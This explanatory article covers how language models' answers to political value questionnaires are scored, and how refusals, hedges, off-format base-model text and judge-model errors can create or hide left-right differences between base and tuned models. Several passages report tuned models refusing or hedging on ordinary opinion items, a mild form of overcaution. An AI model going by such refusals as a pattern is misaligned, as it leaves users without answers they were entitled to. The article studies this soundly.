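# Scoring refusals, hedges and invalid responses when measuring the values of language models

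## How value questionnaires are scored and why some responses get no score

Value questionnaires use a respondent's answers to a set of questions or statements to place them on a moral or political scale. Most were written for people. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also given them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually to learn whether a model's answers lean left or right. A person filling in a form ticks a box or leaves the item blank, but a language model produces text, which often matches none of the answer options. The researcher then has to decide how a response that takes no position affects the model's score, and this decision can create or hide a difference between two models.

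Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, define a model's ideology as the relatively stable pattern of positions it expresses when asked political questions repeatedly. They make no claim about beliefs inside the model. The definition is sensible, but it doesn't settle how to count hedged responses. If a model answers half the questions with "it depends", those responses could be treated as adding nothing to the pattern or as a large part of it.

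### Base models and post-trained models

A language model computes how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is after a given stretch of text, and it writes by adding one token after another. Developers first train it only to continue documents from an enormous collection, which produces a base model. The developers of the Olmo 3 family of models published all their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that they trained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then for a shorter stretch on long documents.

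A base model has not been trained as an assistant, so when a user types a question, the model produces whatever would plausibly come next in a document containing the question. This may be an answer or another question.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes the usual stages. The model first learns to imitate example dialogues, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then teaches it, for instance, to favour the better of two candidate answers. Ettinger and colleagues, who developed Olmo 3, add a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, partly on the basis of automatic checks. A model that has gone through such stages is called a post-trained model, or "tuned model" for short. The distinction between base and tuned models is not sharp, because Ettinger and colleagues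 deliberately mixed instruction data into the later part of base training. A recent base model may therefore answer questions in the expected form more often than an older one.

Researchers compare a base model with its tuned version to learn where the model's leanings come from. If a chatbot's answers lean left, the leaning may come from the pretraining documents or from the example dialogues and preference judgments that the developer chose later, and any remedy would depend on which. The obvious test is to give both models the same questionnaire and subtract one score from the other.

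Published comparisons disagree about whether models get their values from pre-training documents or from post-training. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, collected 88,110 responses from eleven models. In all three open model families they tested, the base models scored around zero and the tuned versions were clearly to the left of them, which suggests that the lean comes from post-training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that the smaller Olmo 3 base model already took the same sides on policy issues as its tuned versions, only more weakly, which suggests that the positions come from the pre-training documents. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models through post-training and concluded that supervised fine-tuning generally sets the values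 a model expresses and that later preference training rarely changes them much.

A base model's score near zero may come from balanced opinions or from text that has hardly anything to do with the questions. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave eleven political tests to 24 conversational models and five base models. The base models scored close to the political centre, but so did a set of randomly chosen answers, so Rozado called the base-model results inconclusive.

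### The Political Compass Test

Many of these studies use the Political Compass Test, a free online quiz that the political journalist Wayne Brittenden launched in 2000. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) describes it in full. The quiz has 62 one-sentence statements on six topics: the respondent's country and the world (7 statements), the economy (14), personal social values (18), wider society (12), religion (5) and sex (6). For each statement the respondent picks "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives two coordinates, one on an economic axis from left to right and one on a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

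The Political Compass Test has well-known faults. Faulborn and colleagues point out that there is little documentation of how its makers developed the statements or tested them on people, that some statements are irrelevant to politics (one is about astrology), and that others are loaded. They compared the test with political items from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey of attitudes in many countries. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass statement that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, which counts as a right-wing answer. It also agreed with a survey item that government should do more to provide for everyone, which counts as a left-wing answer. Across all items, GPT-3.5 looked more biased on the Political Compass Test than on the survey, though the two instruments ranked the models in broadly similar order.

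Researchers still use the Political Compass test because it is convenient. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that fixed options flatten complex beliefs, but describes the format as consistent and efficient enough for experiments with millions of responses. As recently as July 2026, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reported Political Compass coordinates for several models, obtained by submitting 62 answers per model to the official website. The test is also useful for studying non-answers because it has no neutral option for recording a response that takes no side, which makes the problem hard to overlook.

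### From a prompt to a score

Take one statement from the test, "The rich are too highly taxed", and follow it through the measurement.

The researcher first writes a prompt. The version that Röttger and colleagues used asks for the model's opinion on a proposition, then gives the statement and the four numbered options. Rozado wrapped every item in an introductory and a closing phrase, drawn at random from two lists, and sent each item in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The closing phrase matters particularly for base models, because a line such as "I select the answer:" makes one of the listed options a likely continuation of the document. Bhatia and colleagues similarly ended their prompts for base models with the word "Response:".

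The model then generates text, which may be as short as "2) Disagree" or as long as a paragraph that argues against lower taxes without repeating the wording of any option.

Next, a person or program has to match this text to an option. Röttger and colleagues wrote a program that searches for fixed strings. It counts a response as valid if it mentions exactly one option, and as invalid if it begins with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This works for short replies, but a long reply can express an option without naming it, so Rozado used a judge model, a second language model that classifies the responses of the first. This step determines whether a response counts as an answer or a non-answer, meaning a response that picks no position the scale can score.

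On a simple left-right scale, a left-wing answer scores −1 and a right-wing answer +1. The sign depends on the statement as well as the chosen option. Agreeing that the rich pay too much tax counts as right-wing, whereas agreeing that government should take more responsibility for people's welfare counts as left-wing. Someone has to decide the direction of each statement, and it is not always obvious. In *Only a Little to the Left*, two authors independently labelled 89 statements as left or right, and their agreement was substantial but imperfect (a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The official Political Compass scoring also distinguishes "agree" from "strongly agree", a distinction that simpler scales drop.

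Last comes the average. If s₁, s₂, …, sₙ are the numbers for n responses, the model's score is

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

and it lies between −1 (every answer left) and +1 (every answer right). Published scores are often elaborations of this. Faulborn and colleagues take the share of responses that agree with right-wing statements minus the share that disagree with them, do the same for left-wing statements, and halve the difference between the two results, which again gives a number from −1 to +1. Many studies also average over repeated questions, since a model's reply can change with the wording or from one run to the next. Ceron and colleagues put each of 239 policy statements to a model in six versions, with twelve different instructions and thirty runs of each, so that 2,160 responses stand behind every statement.

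This many repetitions make the average more stable, but they don't help with a response that has no number. The formula requires a value of s for each of the n responses, so the researcher must either assign a value to a non-answer or leave it out and reduce n. Neither the questionnaire nor the model's text determines which to do.

### How the two kinds of model fail to answer

The following responses to the statement about taxing the rich are invented, but each is of a common type.

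| Response | What it is | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "2) Disagree" | Answer | −1 |
| "I agree. Taxes this high discourage people from working." | Answer | +1 |
| "As an AI, I have no political views, so I can't choose one of these." | Refusal | None |
| "Some economists think high rates deter investment, others see room to raise them. Much depends on what you value." | Hedge | None |
| "The poor are too highly taxed. 1) Strongly disagree 2) Disagree 3) Agree 4) Strongly agree. The middle class is" | Off-format response | None |

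Refusals and hedges are typical of tuned models. A model refuses when it declines to discuss the question or give a view, and hedges when it discusses the question but takes no clear side or heavily qualifies the side it takes. Post-training can teach these habits directly. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 3 base model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, barely changed that probability. The researchers think WildChat probably had this effect because its replies come from GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral replies that resemble refusals.

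The last response in the table is what a base model tends to produce. A statement followed by four numbered options looks like a page from a questionnaire, which normally continues with another statement, so the model writes one. This is a competent continuation of the document, but it contains no opinion on taxes. Other off-format responses are incoherent. A hedge, by contrast, responds to the question, and a user of the chatbot would receive the same response.

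The share of responses that yield a score is the model's coverage:

coverage = number of scored responses / number of all responses

Coverage often differs between the two models in a comparison, and either the base model or the tuned one can have more invalid responses. In Rozado's tests, an average of 42% of base-model responses were invalid, against 11% for conversational models. GPT-4's rate was 33%, mostly because of frequent disclaimers that it had no political preferences. A tuned model can give hardly any valid answers when the prompt is less insistent on choosing an option. Coverage can also be nearly equal. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) reports that 21.8% of responses to World Values Survey items were invalid for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 22.6% for the tuned version, and attributes both rates to weak instruction-following.

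Two models can answer the same share of items and still have scores that aren't comparable. One may have skipped items roughly at random, as would happen if it occasionally lost track of the questionnaire, while the other skipped the items on which opinion is most divided. Their average scores would then be based on different questions.

### A running example

This example uses invented data to compare the ways of handling non-answers on equal terms. A base model and its tuned version each give 100 responses to items on a single left-right axis. Every left-wing answer scores −1 and every right-wing answer +1.

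| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Left (−1) | 36 | 28 |
| Right (+1) | 24 | 12 |
| Hedges | 0 | 40 |
| Refusals | 0 | 20 |
| Off-format responses | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Coverage | 60% | 40% |

The example separates the types of failure so that the effect of each scoring rule is easy to trace. In practice, base models sometimes produce text that reads like a hedge, and tuned models sometimes ignore the requested format. The tuned model also has lower coverage in the example, which can happen when the prompt does not require a choice.

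The measured gap is the tuned model's average score minus the base model's, so a negative gap means that the tuned model scored further to the left. For the same 200 responses, the gap ranges from −0.20 to +0.04 depending only on the scoring rule. A researcher could therefore report that post-training moved the model to the left or that it moved the model very slightly to the right.

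## Telling refusals, hedges and off-format text apart

The running example assumes that the 200 responses are already labelled as 40 hedges, 20 refusals and so on. In a real study, researchers have to label the responses before they can apply a scoring rule, and the effect of a rule such as "leave refusals out" depends on which responses they label as refusals. They use string-matching programs, judge models and human coders, often in combination. Each method makes different kinds of mistakes, some of which affect base models more than tuned ones.

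### String matching

A string-matching program compares a response with a list of phrases and outputs one of the answer options or a label such as "refusal" or "invalid". The method takes little compute, and anyone with the code can reproduce the result. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used it to survey 28 models on 1,367 moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. The program looked first for an exact copy of a permitted answer, then for common variations seen in early trials, and finally for matches between word stems.

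A program that searches for listed phrases can miss answers worded differently, and it can also match a phrase that doesn't have its usual meaning. In early trials by Scherrer and colleagues, some models replied that an AI assistant could not make moral decisions for the user, so the researchers added instructions that forbade answers beginning with "As an AI language model" or "I cannot". Some models, particularly the smaller ones, then copied "I cannot" from these instructions and often continued with random text. A program that searches for "I cannot" at the start of a response would count these responses as refusals, even though the models had copied the phrase from the prompt.

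The researchers noticed the copying in scenarios with an obvious right answer and did not count it as refusal there. In the scenarios without an obvious answer, three small models had some of the highest refusal rates. Larger models with high rates mostly referred to the scenario when they refused, while the small ones often wrote just "I cannot" or something similar. Some of the small models' refusals may therefore have been copies too. The label affected the results because the researchers excluded invalid answers from their calculations. When a model gave no valid answer to a scenario in one prompt format, they set the probability of each action to 0.5.

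This survey dates from mid-2023, and all 28 models had been fine-tuned. The problem could well be worse for base models, because repeating a phrase from the prompt is often a plausible way to continue the document. A researcher can reduce the risk by keeping refusal phrases out of the prompt, or by reading a sample of the responses the program labelled as refusals.

### Judge models

A judge model takes the question, the response and a rubric (instructions that define the possible labels) and outputs one of those labels. It can recognise an opinion in unfamiliar wording, but the result depends on which labels the rubric offers. Röttger and colleagues reviewed twelve studies that used the Political Compass Test and found only two that allowed more open-ended responses. Both used classifiers that could output only "agree" or "disagree", so a response that argued both sides had to receive one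 of those labels.

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, used a more careful design. They analysed the descriptions that 14 models gave of 2,371 political figures in up to six languages, and they divided refusals into types according to how the refusal arises:

| Type of refusal | What the user receives | How the researchers detected it |
|---|---|---|
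| Error | An error message from the service, with no response from the model | Logs of the requests |
| Canned | A preset denial that appears to replace the model's response | Identical text in response to different questions |
| Generated | A denial in the model's own varying words | A judge model |

The judge model used the person's Wikipedia page as a reference and labeled each response a broad match, a mismatch or a refusal. The mismatch label separated invented biographies from refusals. Of 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals and 8.8% were invented. A judge that could only choose between "proper answer" and "refusal" might have counted invented biographies as refusals and reported a refusal rate as high as 12.1%.

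A value questionnaire needs a similar extra label for off-format text, but the questionnaire has no reference page, so the judge has to recognise incoherence from the response alone. Distinguishing types of refusal also matters when the two models run on different systems. Noels and colleagues assume that error refusals and canned refusals come from filters around the model, and that generated refusals come from its fine-tuning. If a researcher runs an open base model locally and uses the tuned model through a commercial service, error refusals can appear only in the tuned model's results, and they are not evidence of how post-training affected the model's values.

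### Human coding and the word "refusal"

Human coders read each response and label it according to written instructions. Usually two people work independently, then settle disagreements by discussion or by asking a third person. Human coding is too slow for a study with tens of thousands of responses, so researchers mostly use it to check another method on a sample or to find out what kinds of responses a broad label covers.

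Röttger and colleagues did the second of these for the label "invalid". In January 2024 they gave the Political Compass Test to ten tuned models without telling them that they had to choose an option. They then sampled 100 of the invalid responses, evenly across the models. Two of the researchers flagged every response in which the model stated that it could not express an opinion. Separately, they gave each response one of four labels.

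| What the coders recorded | Responses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Separate flag: model states that it cannot express an opinion | 95 |
| Label: argues for both sides | 63 |
| Label: argues for one side | 22 |
| Label: refuses to answer | 6 |
| Label: none of these | 9 |

Either 95 or 6 of these responses were refusals, depending on the definition, so two studies could report refusal rates that far apart for the same text. At least 89 contained a disclaimer about having no opinions but did not refuse, and most of those discussed the question. A both-sides response of this kind is better classed as a hedge. The models in this sample are long out of date, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest, but the word "refusal" is still ambiguous.

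The two coders had designed the study together, but they still found it hard to decide what counted as a refusal. They agreed on the flag for every response but disagreed on the four-way label for 18. In ten of these cases, only one coder had chosen "refuses to answer", which is more than the six responses that finally received this label.

Their overall agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.66. Kappa corrects the observed agreement for the agreement that would arise by chance:

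κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of responses on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in the usual proportions. The coders agreed on 82% of responses. Because 63% of the responses argued both sides, two people labelling at random in the table's proportions would agree on about 46%. This gives (0.82 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or about 0.67, which is very close to the published figure, calculated with a variant called Fleiss' kappa. Raw agreement can therefore be high when one label is very common, even if the coders have trouble with the rare ones.

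### A disclaimer followed by an opinion

Suppose a model responds to the statement about taxing the rich with "As an AI, I don't hold political opinions, but the evidence suggests that top earners could pay more." A program that checks the opening words will label this a refusal. A judge model that has to name the option the response supports will probably choose "disagree", which scores −1, and both will have followed their instructions correctly.

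Responses that include a disclaimer but still take a side are common enough to matter. Only five of the 100 responses that Röttger and colleagues annotated lacked a disclaimer, so at least 17 of the 22 that argued for one side must have contained one. Scherrer and colleagues also noticed that some of their models stated a preference alongside a disclaimer. Weakly expressed opinions remain difficult to classify in recent work. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) checked 90 classifications from cases where their methods disagreed and found 22 weakly expressed stances but only three errors by the judge.

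In the running example, suppose 10 of the tuned model's 40 hedges have this form and all ten lean left. If the researcher averages only the scored responses and treats the ten as non-answers, the tuned model scores (12 − 28) / 40 = −0.40. If the researcher scores them as left-wing answers, it scores (12 − 38) / 50 = −0.52. The base model stays at −0.20, so the measured gap grows from −0.20 to −0.32, although neither model's responses have changed.

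Rubrics also differ on whether a response that takes no side is a refusal. A narrow rubric counts only responses that decline to answer, which is roughly how Röttger and colleagues used the term. A broad rubric also counts responses that describe the different sides without endorsing any, as *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) does. The tuned model in the running example has a refusal rate of 20% under the narrow rubric and 60% under the broad one.

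The broad rubric suits a study of whether users find out a system's position, since neither a refusal nor a balanced essay reveals it. It is less suitable for studying how helpful the system is, because a balanced essay may be what the user wanted. It also hides the difference between a model that has learned to discuss both sides and one that has learned to decline, which matters for research on post-training. The greatest risk is in comparing rates across studies. A reader who sees 20% in one paper and 60% in another may conclude that the models differ when only the rubrics differ.

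One solution is to give mixed responses their own label. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, does this and then repeats its main comparisons without the mixed responses. The increases in refusal after post-training remained, although mixed responses were frequent enough to be a serious limitation. A study using a value questionnaire can likewise calculate the gap with and without the responses that combine a disclaimer with an opinion. If the gap changes direction, the finding depends on how those responses are labelled.

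### Refusals by base models

The base model in the running example never refuses, but real base models sometimes do. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a September 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test of three base models and their tuned versions on 100 harmful requests. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the tuned models refused 90%. A program identified refusals by opening phrases such as "I cannot" and "As an AI", so these base models often used the same wording as an assistant. According to the post's summary, both the base and the tuned models refused only 3% of harmless requests.

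One possible cause is the training data. Text collected after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 contains many chatbot responses, including refusals, and developers sometimes add instruction data to base training. But LLaMA 1 7B, a base model whose training data predate ChatGPT, also refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt compared with the long, moralising ones from its tuned version. Refusals are also common in ordinary writing, and a base model may produce the reply that an assistant in a document would plausibly give.

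This prediction can depend heavily on the prompt. One commenter on the post reported that Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant. The rate was 100% when the prompt opened with a sentence describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, although in many of these responses the model claimed that it didn't understand or couldn't help. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes a related effect, in which two base models handled both benign and unsafe instructions well when the only examples in their prompts were of responses. So a researcher who gives the base model an assistant-style prompt, perhaps to make the comparison fairer, may cause refusals that a plainer prompt would not.

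The same words may also have different internal causes in the base and tuned models, and a classifier given only the text cannot detect this difference. A "refusal direction" is the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and on harmless requests. Adding it to the model's activity makes the model refuse more. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that directions taken from tuned models also worked in their base models, though less cleanly for LLaMA 1. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) confirms this but finds that directions from base models work only to a limited extent in tuned models, because post-training changes the direction.

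All these experiments used harmful or unsafe requests. A statement about taxes is not harmful, and the 3% rate for harmless requests suggests that base models would seldom refuse to respond to one. Researchers should still label each response by its content. A researcher who assumes that every non-answer from a base model is off-format text will leave any refusals out of the comparison.

### How judge errors change the measured gap

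Rozado checked the judge model, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, against his own ratings of a random sample of responses. The ratings matched for 93% of 119 responses from conversational models (kappa = 0.91), but for only 56% of 110 responses from base models (kappa = 0.41). Rozado attributes the difference to base models giving incoherent responses more often. His 42% rate of invalid responses for base models comes from the same judge, so it is also uncertain.

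These tests took place in December 2023 and January 2024, and judge models have improved greatly since then. A current model would presumably make fewer mistakes on clear answers. Incoherent text is a harder case because it may have no correct label.

Errors matter even if they favour neither left nor right. Suppose that a judge reverses the side of an answer with probability e, so that a left-wing answer counts as right-wing or the other way round. If the correct average score is S, the expected measured score is (1 − 2e)S, which is closer to zero. With T for the tuned model and B for the base model, the expected gap is

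measured gap = (1 − 2e_T)S_T − (1 − 2e_B)S_B

If both models have the same true score S, this becomes 2(e_B − e_T)S, which is zero only if the two error rates are equal or S is zero. For example, if both models score −0.40 and the judge reverses 3% of the tuned model's answers and 20% of the base model's, the tuned model's measured score is about −0.38 and the base model's is −0.24. The judge's errors cause the entire gap of −0.14, even though it looks like a leftward shift from post-training.

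A judge can also find answers in text that contains none. In the running example, the base model produces 40 off-format responses. Suppose the judge recognises 20 of them and mistakes the other 20 for answers, while labelling everything else correctly. Averaging the scored responses then gives the following results, with the tuned model always at −0.40:

| How the judge labels the 20 responses | Base model's score | Measured gap |
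|---|---|---|
| Correctly, as off-format | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 10 as left-wing, 10 as right-wing | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| All 20 as left-wing | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| All 20 as right-wing | +0.10 | −0.50 |

With these mistakes, the judge would still agree with a careful human on 80 of the base model's 100 responses, far more than the 56% in Rozado's sample, yet the gap can disappear or more than double. The judge could make such one-sided errors if it tends to choose "agree" for unclear text and most of the statements in question lean the same way. Rozado's separate figures for the two kinds of model are useful because a single accuracy figure for the whole study would hide this problem.

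### Why repeated judging does not reveal the true rate

Running the judge many times on each response and taking the majority label reduces errors that vary randomly between runs, but not errors that the judge repeats every time. If the judge always mislabels responses that open with a disclaimer as refusals, the majority label for those responses will also be wrong.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a stronger result. Their analysis covers any yes-or-no label that a language model assigns, so it applies to the question "Is this response a non-answer?" Let θ be the true share of non-answers, and let s be the number of runs in which the judge says "yes" for a given response. The observed distribution of s across responses, p(s), is a mixture:

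p(s) = (1 − θ)q₀(s) + θq₁(s)

Here q₀ is the distribution of s for real answers and q₁ is the distribution for real non-answers. The researcher sees only p. If q₀ and q₁ both equal p, the judge's labels are unrelated to the truth and the equation holds for every θ from 0 to 1. The data therefore fit any true rate, however many runs there are. Assuming that real non-answers receive at least as many "yes" labels as real answers doesn't help, because the two distributions could still be equal.

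Adding other judge models does not solve the problem by itself either. Language models share much of their training data and many training methods, so they may well make the same mistakes. High agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

What does narrow the range is outside information about the judge's accuracy. Suppose that a separate sample with trusted labels shows that the judge identifies at least a share a of real non-answers and correctly passes at least a share b of real answers. If the judge labels a share w of all responses as non-answers, Chen and colleagues show that the true share must satisfy

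(w + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ w / a

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no label, no narrower range follows from the same information.

In the running example, suppose the judge labels 60% of the tuned model's responses and 40% of the base model's as non-answers. If a and b are both 0.9 for the tuned model, its true rate lies between 56% and 67%. If they are both 0.7 for the base model, its true rate lies between 14% and 57%. These ranges overlap slightly, so either model could have the higher true rate of non-answers.

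a and b should be cautious lower estimates from responses outside the main sample. Because accuracy can differ widely between base and tuned models, each kind of model needs its own set of checked responses. The people who label these sets also need a written rule for classifying balanced discussions and disclaimers followed by opinions, because without one the refusal rate that the judge is meant to estimate has no definite value.

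## Leaving non-answers out

The simplest way to handle a non-answer is to leave it out of the average. In the running example, this leaves 60 scored responses for the base model and 40 for the tuned model:

base model: (24 − 36) / 60 = −0.20

tuned model: (12 − 28) / 40 = −0.40

measured gap: −0.40 − (−0.20) = −0.20

Leaving non-answers out is convenient because researchers don't have to decide how to score a refusal on a left-right scale. But a researcher who describes −0.40 as the tuned model's lean on the whole questionnaire assumes that the 60 unscored responses would also have averaged −0.40.

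Researchers can exclude single responses, questions or whole models. The running example drops single responses. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, does the same with refusals and unreadable outputs, and reports how many there were. A stricter rule drops a question for every model if any model fails to answer it, so that all the scores come from the same questions. Some studies also drop a whole model when too little of its output is usable.

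### The size of the error

Let c be a model's coverage, A the average score of the answers it gave, and M the average score that its non-answers would have had if they had been answers. With a score for every response, the average would be

F = cA + (1 − c)M

Exclusion reports A instead, so the error is

A − F = A − cA − (1 − c)M = (1 − c)(A − M)

Survey researchers use the same formula for people who don't reply. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019), a paper on surveys inside an online product, gives it with the opposite sign because it defines the error as the population's average minus the respondents' average. Only about 0.6% of people responded in that study, so the error would be almost as large as the difference between respondents and everyone else.

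Low coverage does no harm if the missing answers resemble the given ones, since A − M is then zero. In a comparison of two models, one error is subtracted from the other. With T for the tuned model and B for the base model,

error in the gap = (1 − c_T)(A_T − M_T) − (1 − c_B)(A_B − M_B)

Suppose the base model's 40 off-format responses would have split between left and right just as its answers did. The base model's error is then zero, and any error in the measured gap comes from the tuned model's 60 non-answers. If 32 of them would have been left-wing and 28 right-wing, the tuned model's full average would be (40 − 60) / 100 = −0.20, the same as the base model's, and the entire measured gap would be an error. If 27 would have been left-wing and 33 right-wing, the tuned model would be at −0.10, to the right of the base model. So the tuned model is to the left of the base model only if its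 unscored responses also lean left, though they can lean less strongly than the scored ones. A later section gives the full range of gaps that missing answers allow.

All this assumes that a non-answer conceals an answer. That is often reasonable for a person, who may have a view on taxes and prefer not to write it down. But a base model that continues the questionnaire with another statement has not withheld an opinion on the first one. For a language model, M has a value only if the researcher specifies a procedure that would have produced an answer, such as a prompt that forces a choice, and two such procedures may produce different answers. If a hedge is the model's stable position, no answer is missing, and −0.40 is just the average of the other 40 responses.

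### Missing at random and missing not at random

Whether A and M differ depends on why answers are missing. *Balanced k-nearest neighbor imputation* (2015), a paper on filling gaps in survey data, sets out three cases in terms that go back to the statistician Donald Rubin:

- Data are *missing completely at random* if every answer has the same chance of being missing.
- They are *missing at random* if the chance varies only with things the researcher knows, such as the topic of the question. Among questions on the same topic, it then has nothing to do with what the answer would have been.
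- They are *missing not at random* if the chance depends on the answer itself, even among questions that are alike in every way the researcher has recorded.

Answers that are missing completely at random reduce precision but cause no bias, as *A Case Study of Nonresponse Bias Analysis In Educational Assessment Surveys* (2021) points out. The loss of precision can still be serious. If the responses in the running example are independent, the measured gap of −0.20 has a standard error of about 0.19, so it could easily be due to chance. With full coverage and the same averages, the standard error would be 0.13.

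"Missing at random" is a misleading name, since it allows very uneven gaps. Suppose that half of the items are about taxes and half about abortion. A model answers 90% of the tax items, with an average of −0.20, and 10% of the abortion items, with an average of −0.80. The average of all its answers is 0.9 × (−0.20) + 0.1 × (−0.80) = −0.26, because nearly all of them are about taxes. If the gaps within each topic have nothing to do with the side the model would have taken, the researcher can average each topic separately and then take the mean of the two, which gives −0.50. (Asking each question many times creates a similar weighting problem between single items, which a later section covers.)

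No such correction is available when answers are missing not at random. If the model declines an abortion item mainly when its answer would have been conservative, the answers it does give on that topic are skewed, and the size of the skew can't be estimated from those answers.

### Why tuned models' answers are probably not missing at random

*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) attributes refusals on value questions to safety training that makes models avoid taking a side on controversial issues. This can't be the whole explanation, because a tuned Llama 3.1 model also had a high refusal rate on a comparatively neutral question about environmental protection. Still, such training means that the questions on which left and right disagree most are likely to have the most missing answers.

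Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured these gaps in *Framing the Narrative*. They gave language models questions from national election surveys, each after an invented description of the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the questions about abortion but only 2.5% of those about the war in Ukraine. Differences between topics are compatible with answers missing at random, but refusals also varied with the user's ideology. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5% of the prompts with a conservative user and 16.2% of those with a liberal one. Llama 4 Scout refused 13.5% and 3.1%, respectively.

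The models' answers in this experiment tended to move towards the user's stated ideology. The missing answers would therefore probably have been more conservative than the given ones, which makes an average without them too liberal. The researchers could correct for this because they had written the user descriptions and knew which prompts mentioned a conservative. An ordinary questionnaire has no such descriptions, so researchers can't use them to tell which way a missing answer would have gone.

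To check their results, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared only pairs of prompts that differed solely in the user's ideology and that the model had answered in both versions. For most models this changed little. The difference between answers to liberal and conservative users, on a five-point scale, fell from 0.615 to 0.579 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 1.121 to 1.084 for Llama 4 Scout. So excluding non-answers can do almost no harm even when a fair number of answers are missing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, however, gave a usable rating for only 59% of the prompts, and most of its other responses were overviews of the issue that never stated a rating. Ratings were missing from 47% of its responses to conservative users and 37% of those to liberal users. The difference between its answers to the two groups was 1.06 with all available answers and 0.90 with matched ones, and the researchers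 dropped the model from this part of the study. As they acknowledge, matching can't determine what the remaining missing responses would have contained.

Refusals can also be more common on one side of a single topic. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to write short texts in 16 languages that argued for, argued against or were neutral about positions on 14 political topics. The models declined to write the case against a position 2.86 times as often as the case for it. Writing an argument on request is a different task from giving an opinion, so this ratio doesn't apply to questionnaires. But it shows that sorting responses by topic may not be enough to remove the bias.

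Surveys of people have the same problem with "don't know" answers. In *Silent Identities*, Krell describes a question in the 1992 American National Election Study about government efforts to integrate schools. Over a third of respondents chose "don't know", and the rest were overwhelmingly in favour. Many of the "don't know" group opposed integration but feared the disapproval of others, so leaving them out overstated public support. The direction of such a bias is hard to guess in advance. In a 2022 survey of 60,000 Americans, Krell found that people who were "not sure" whether they owned a gun were 19 to 28 points more conservative on policy than other respondents, while those "not sure" about the economy were 8 to 19 points more liberal. For comparison, self-described liberals and conservatives were about 50 points apart.

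A base model's failures to answer may instead come mostly from the layout of the prompt and have little to do with an item's political content. Its answers would then be closer to missing completely at random, and leaving non-answers out would bias the tuned model's score but hardly affect the base model's. The comparison would be unfair even with the same rule for both models, because the rule would remove different kinds of response from each.

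### A comparison of base and tuned models with and without neutral answers

A November 2026 study by Osman and colleagues shows how much this can matter for matched pairs of models. Their benchmark, WorldPOLL, uses 4,600 posts on X by about 200 politicians in 23 countries, half of them from ruling parties or blocs and half from the opposition. For each post, a model received five multiple-choice prompts that asked its view in different words, such as whether it agreed with the post, supported it or viewed it favourably. The model first had to identify the post's position and then choose "support", "oppose", "neutral" or "not sure". The researchers set the models to give their most probable output each time, so that differences between the five answers would come from the wording and not from chance.

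They then measured how often the five answers agreed, first with all answers and then without "neutral" and "not sure". For three model families they did this for both the base model and its tuned version:

| | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral answers, base | 3.1% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Neutral answers, tuned | 22.1% | 11.4% | 16.2% |
| Agreement with all answers, base | 60.8% | 56.9% | 56.5% |
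| Agreement with all answers, tuned | 49.5% | 61.7% | 54.2% |
| Agreement without neutral and not sure, base | 67.8% | 70.1% | 63.0% |
| Agreement without neutral and not sure, tuned | 68.2% | 73.9% | 70.3% |

When all answers are counted, post-training appears to make Gemma much less consistent, with agreement falling by 11 percentage points. Without the neutral and not-sure answers, Gemma's agreement barely changes. Leaving out those answers also turns Qwen's fall of about 2 points into a rise of about 7. Only Llama's result is similar either way, with a gain of 4 or 5 points.

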